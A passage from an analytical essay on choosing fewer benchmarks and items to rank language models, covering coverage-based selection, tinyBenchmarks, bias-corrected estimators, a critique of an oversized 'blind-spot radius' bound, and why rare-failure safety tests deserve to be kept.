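Wang chooses benchmarks by coverage instead. Each benchmark has a column in the correlation matrix that lists its correlations with every benchmark in the suite. The columns of the chosen benchmarks define a set of directions, and coverage is the share of the suite's total variance that lies in those directions. For the stronger half of the models, seven of the 12 language benchmarks were enough to reach 90% coverage. MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU were among the first four choices in at least 97% of 500 resamples, so Wang suggests keeping those four permanently and rotating the others.

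High coverage did not lead to a better ranking. Wang used greedy selection to choose seven of the 12 benchmarks based on an early group of models. When those seven ranked a later group, their ranking had a tau of 0.876 with the full suite's, while seven benchmarks chosen at random averaged 0.887. Greedy selection helped only with very small sets. With two benchmarks, it reached a tau of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for random selection.

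Wang also states that greedy selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. That guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that a benchmark never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, and coverage doesn't always meet this condition. For example, a suite might contain ten identical tests, a test C that is unrelated to them, and a test B that is almost a copy of C but correlates at 0.1 with the ten. B alone covers 21% of the variance and C alone covers 17%, but together they cover 100%, because the small difference between B and C is enough to predict scores on the ten identical tests. With real scores, most of such a small difference would be noise. Coverage can therefore count an ability as measured when no chosen test measures it well.

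### Choosing a hundred items

Questions within a benchmark can also be dropped. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' scores on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 of them, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the score on 100 random questions would typically be off by about 4 points.

One of their methods groups questions that the same earlier models got right. It picks one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. Another uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

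1/(1 + exp(−*α*·*θ* + *β*))

where *θ* is a list of the model's abilities, *α* shows how much the question depends on each ability, and *β* reflects its difficulty. Results from earlier models determine *α* and *β* for every question. A new model answers the 100 chosen questions, which gives an estimate of *θ*, and the formula then predicts its results on the rest.

A related project, *metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2024), covers six benchmarks with 28,632 items. According to Navasardyan and Davtyan's summary, results from more than 5,000 models showed that less than 3% of the items were enough to reconstruct the full scores.

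Carefully selecting items may not add much accuracy. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items. One simple method took random items and used earlier models' results to learn how scores on those items relate to the full score. This cut the average error by 37% compared with a plain average of random items. The best method from *tinyBenchmarks* cut it by 30%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%. Most of the benefit came from learning how item scores relate to full scores, so almost any sample of items would do.

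That relationship also explains why these methods become less accurate on models stronger than those used to fit them. On those stronger models, most methods did no better than a plain average. Maia Polo and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, since patterns of correct answers can change over time or differ for a model specialised in one field.

One method stayed ahead of the plain average. It predicts the new model's result on every item from how earlier models did on that item, then corrects for bias:

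estimate = average on the sample + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sample)

Here *n* is the number of items in the sample and *N* the number in the full benchmark. If the sample contains easy items, the predictions for it will be higher than for the rest, and the correction lowers the estimate. If the predictions are useless, the correction is close to zero and the result is roughly the plain average. The advantage over the plain average was modest and shrank as the new models became better than the earlier ones. Someone testing a new frontier model should therefore run the full benchmark if possible, or otherwise present the result as an estimate from a small random sample and report its standard error.

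### A blind-spot bound that is too large

Any suite leaves some abilities untested, and Wang tries to calculate how much this could matter. The theory treats a set of capabilities as a shape in many dimensions and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two different shapes can have the same width in every measured direction and still differ in between. The "blind-spot radius" is meant to limit how different they can be:

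radius ≈ 2*R*ω

*R* is the population radius, the distance from the average model to the most unusual one. ω is the largest gap in the measurements, the angle between the direction furthest from any benchmark and the benchmark nearest to it. Wang's formula defines ω as the arccosine of an absolute value, which cannot exceed π/2 (about 1.57), but all three published angles are larger than that.

| Suite (stronger half of models) | *R* | Published ω | Published radius | 2*R* |
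|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 5.05 | 2.10 | 21.2 | 10.1 |
| 12-benchmark suite | 7.30 | 1.89 | 27.6 | 14.6 |
| LiveBench | 4.30 | 1.88 | 16.1 | 8.6 |

The radii are also too large to be informative. Two shapes that both fit inside a ball of radius *R* can be at most 2*R* apart, a limit that also appears in Wang's own theorem, and every published radius is about twice that limit. Correcting the angles might not make the radii informative, because the formula gives less than 2*R* only when ω is below 1.

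Wang concludes that a ranking of two models on the Open LLM Leaderboard is unreliable if they are less than 21.2 units apart. No two models in that population can be more than 10.1 units apart, so the rule would reject every comparison, even one between the best and worst models. The claim that the blind spot is 52 to 127 times larger than statistical noise uses the same radii, so it fails too.

### Splitting the suite in half

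Wang's split-suite experiment doesn't depend on the bound. Wang took the 148 strongest models on the 12 benchmarks and randomly divided the benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of trials, the two sets had different top-ranked models. On average, 2.83 of the top five models on one set were missing from the top five on the other.

Near-ties can explain almost all of this. Wang estimates that the top 20 models form two groups of ten, and that the models within each group can't be reliably separated. If the top ten were exactly tied and each half of the suite ordered them at random, the two halves would have different leaders in 90% of trials, and 2.5 of the top five would differ on average. With 12 tied models, the figures would be 92% and 2.9, very close to what Wang found.

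If the two halves had been unrelated, the leader would have changed in 99% of trials, as would 4.8 of the top five models on average. The halves therefore agreed fairly well on which models belong near the top, but not on their order within that group. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, with one better at mathematics and another at following instructions. Using only the stronger half of the models also reduced the agreement.

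The experiment is good evidence against announcing a single winner when the leading models have almost the same average. Wang's suggestion to report groups of tied models is sensible and doesn't depend on the bound.

### Tests for ranking and tests for rare failures

All these selection methods keep tests on which models differ. Suppose 99 of 100 models score 100% on a test of whether they refuse to help with a nerve agent, and one model scores 0%. The test's Gini coefficient is 0.01. Even if no other test predicts the result, this test's utility in the physical-AI audit would be 0.01, about the same as that of the benchmark chosen tenth of 12. An evaluator who kept the top four would drop the only test that identifies the dangerous model.

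Small sets of items can similarly miss rare failures. A hundred items may be enough to estimate an average score, but if a model fails on one request in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that a random hundred will contain no failures. Items chosen because they separate earlier models could miss even more, because this selection leaves out items that all those models passed, and the new model may fail some of them.

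A predicted score also can't replace a test when a single failure matters. A model that does well on nine safety tests will probably do well on a tenth, but that is a weak basis for releasing a model that could cause serious harm. Before dropping a safety test, an evaluator should consider how many independent requests it contains and whether any other test would reveal the same failure. The test's correlation with the rest of the suite matters much less.

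A redundant test may be worth dropping from a safety suite if it repeats another test's requests. The money would be better spent on new kinds of requests.

### Deciding whether to add a test

1. Decide what the test is for. If it checks for a serious failure that no other test covers, include it whatever its correlations, and make sure it has enough independent items for the failure rate that matters. The remaining steps are for tests used to compare models.
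2. Compare its items and scoring rules with those of the existing tests. Remove copied items, and check whether a new name or format hides a familiar task.
3. Run it on models from many different families, including recent ones, and repeat some runs with different prompts and random seeds to estimate its reliability.
4. Predict its scores from the existing tests, using models that had no part in fitting the prediction. The share of its variance that is both new and lasting is roughly its reliability minus the held-out *R*².
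5. Set its weight before looking at how the ranking changes. If it measures the same ability as an existing test, let the two share one weight.
6. Recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights, and report models as tied if their order keeps changing.

The fourth step helps separate new information from noise. Where2Place has only 100 items, and luck in the choice of items accounts for about 6% of the variance in its scores, so its reliability is at most about 0.94. The other physical-AI benchmarks predict 73% of the variance, so up to about 21% could be new information. For RealWorldQA, the reliability is at most 0.96 and the held-out *R*² is 0.32, which leaves up to 64%. The 21% and 64% are upper limits because they ignore noise from prompts and from how evaluators extract answers. If repeated runs showed that RealWorldQA's reliability was 0.40, only about 8% would be new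 information.

A low figure justifies running a test less often, but not deleting it. An evaluator can drop Where2Place from routine comparisons and still run it on each new generation of models. If its scores begin to differ from those of RefSpatial-Bench, the two tests are no longer substitutes and both belong in the suite.
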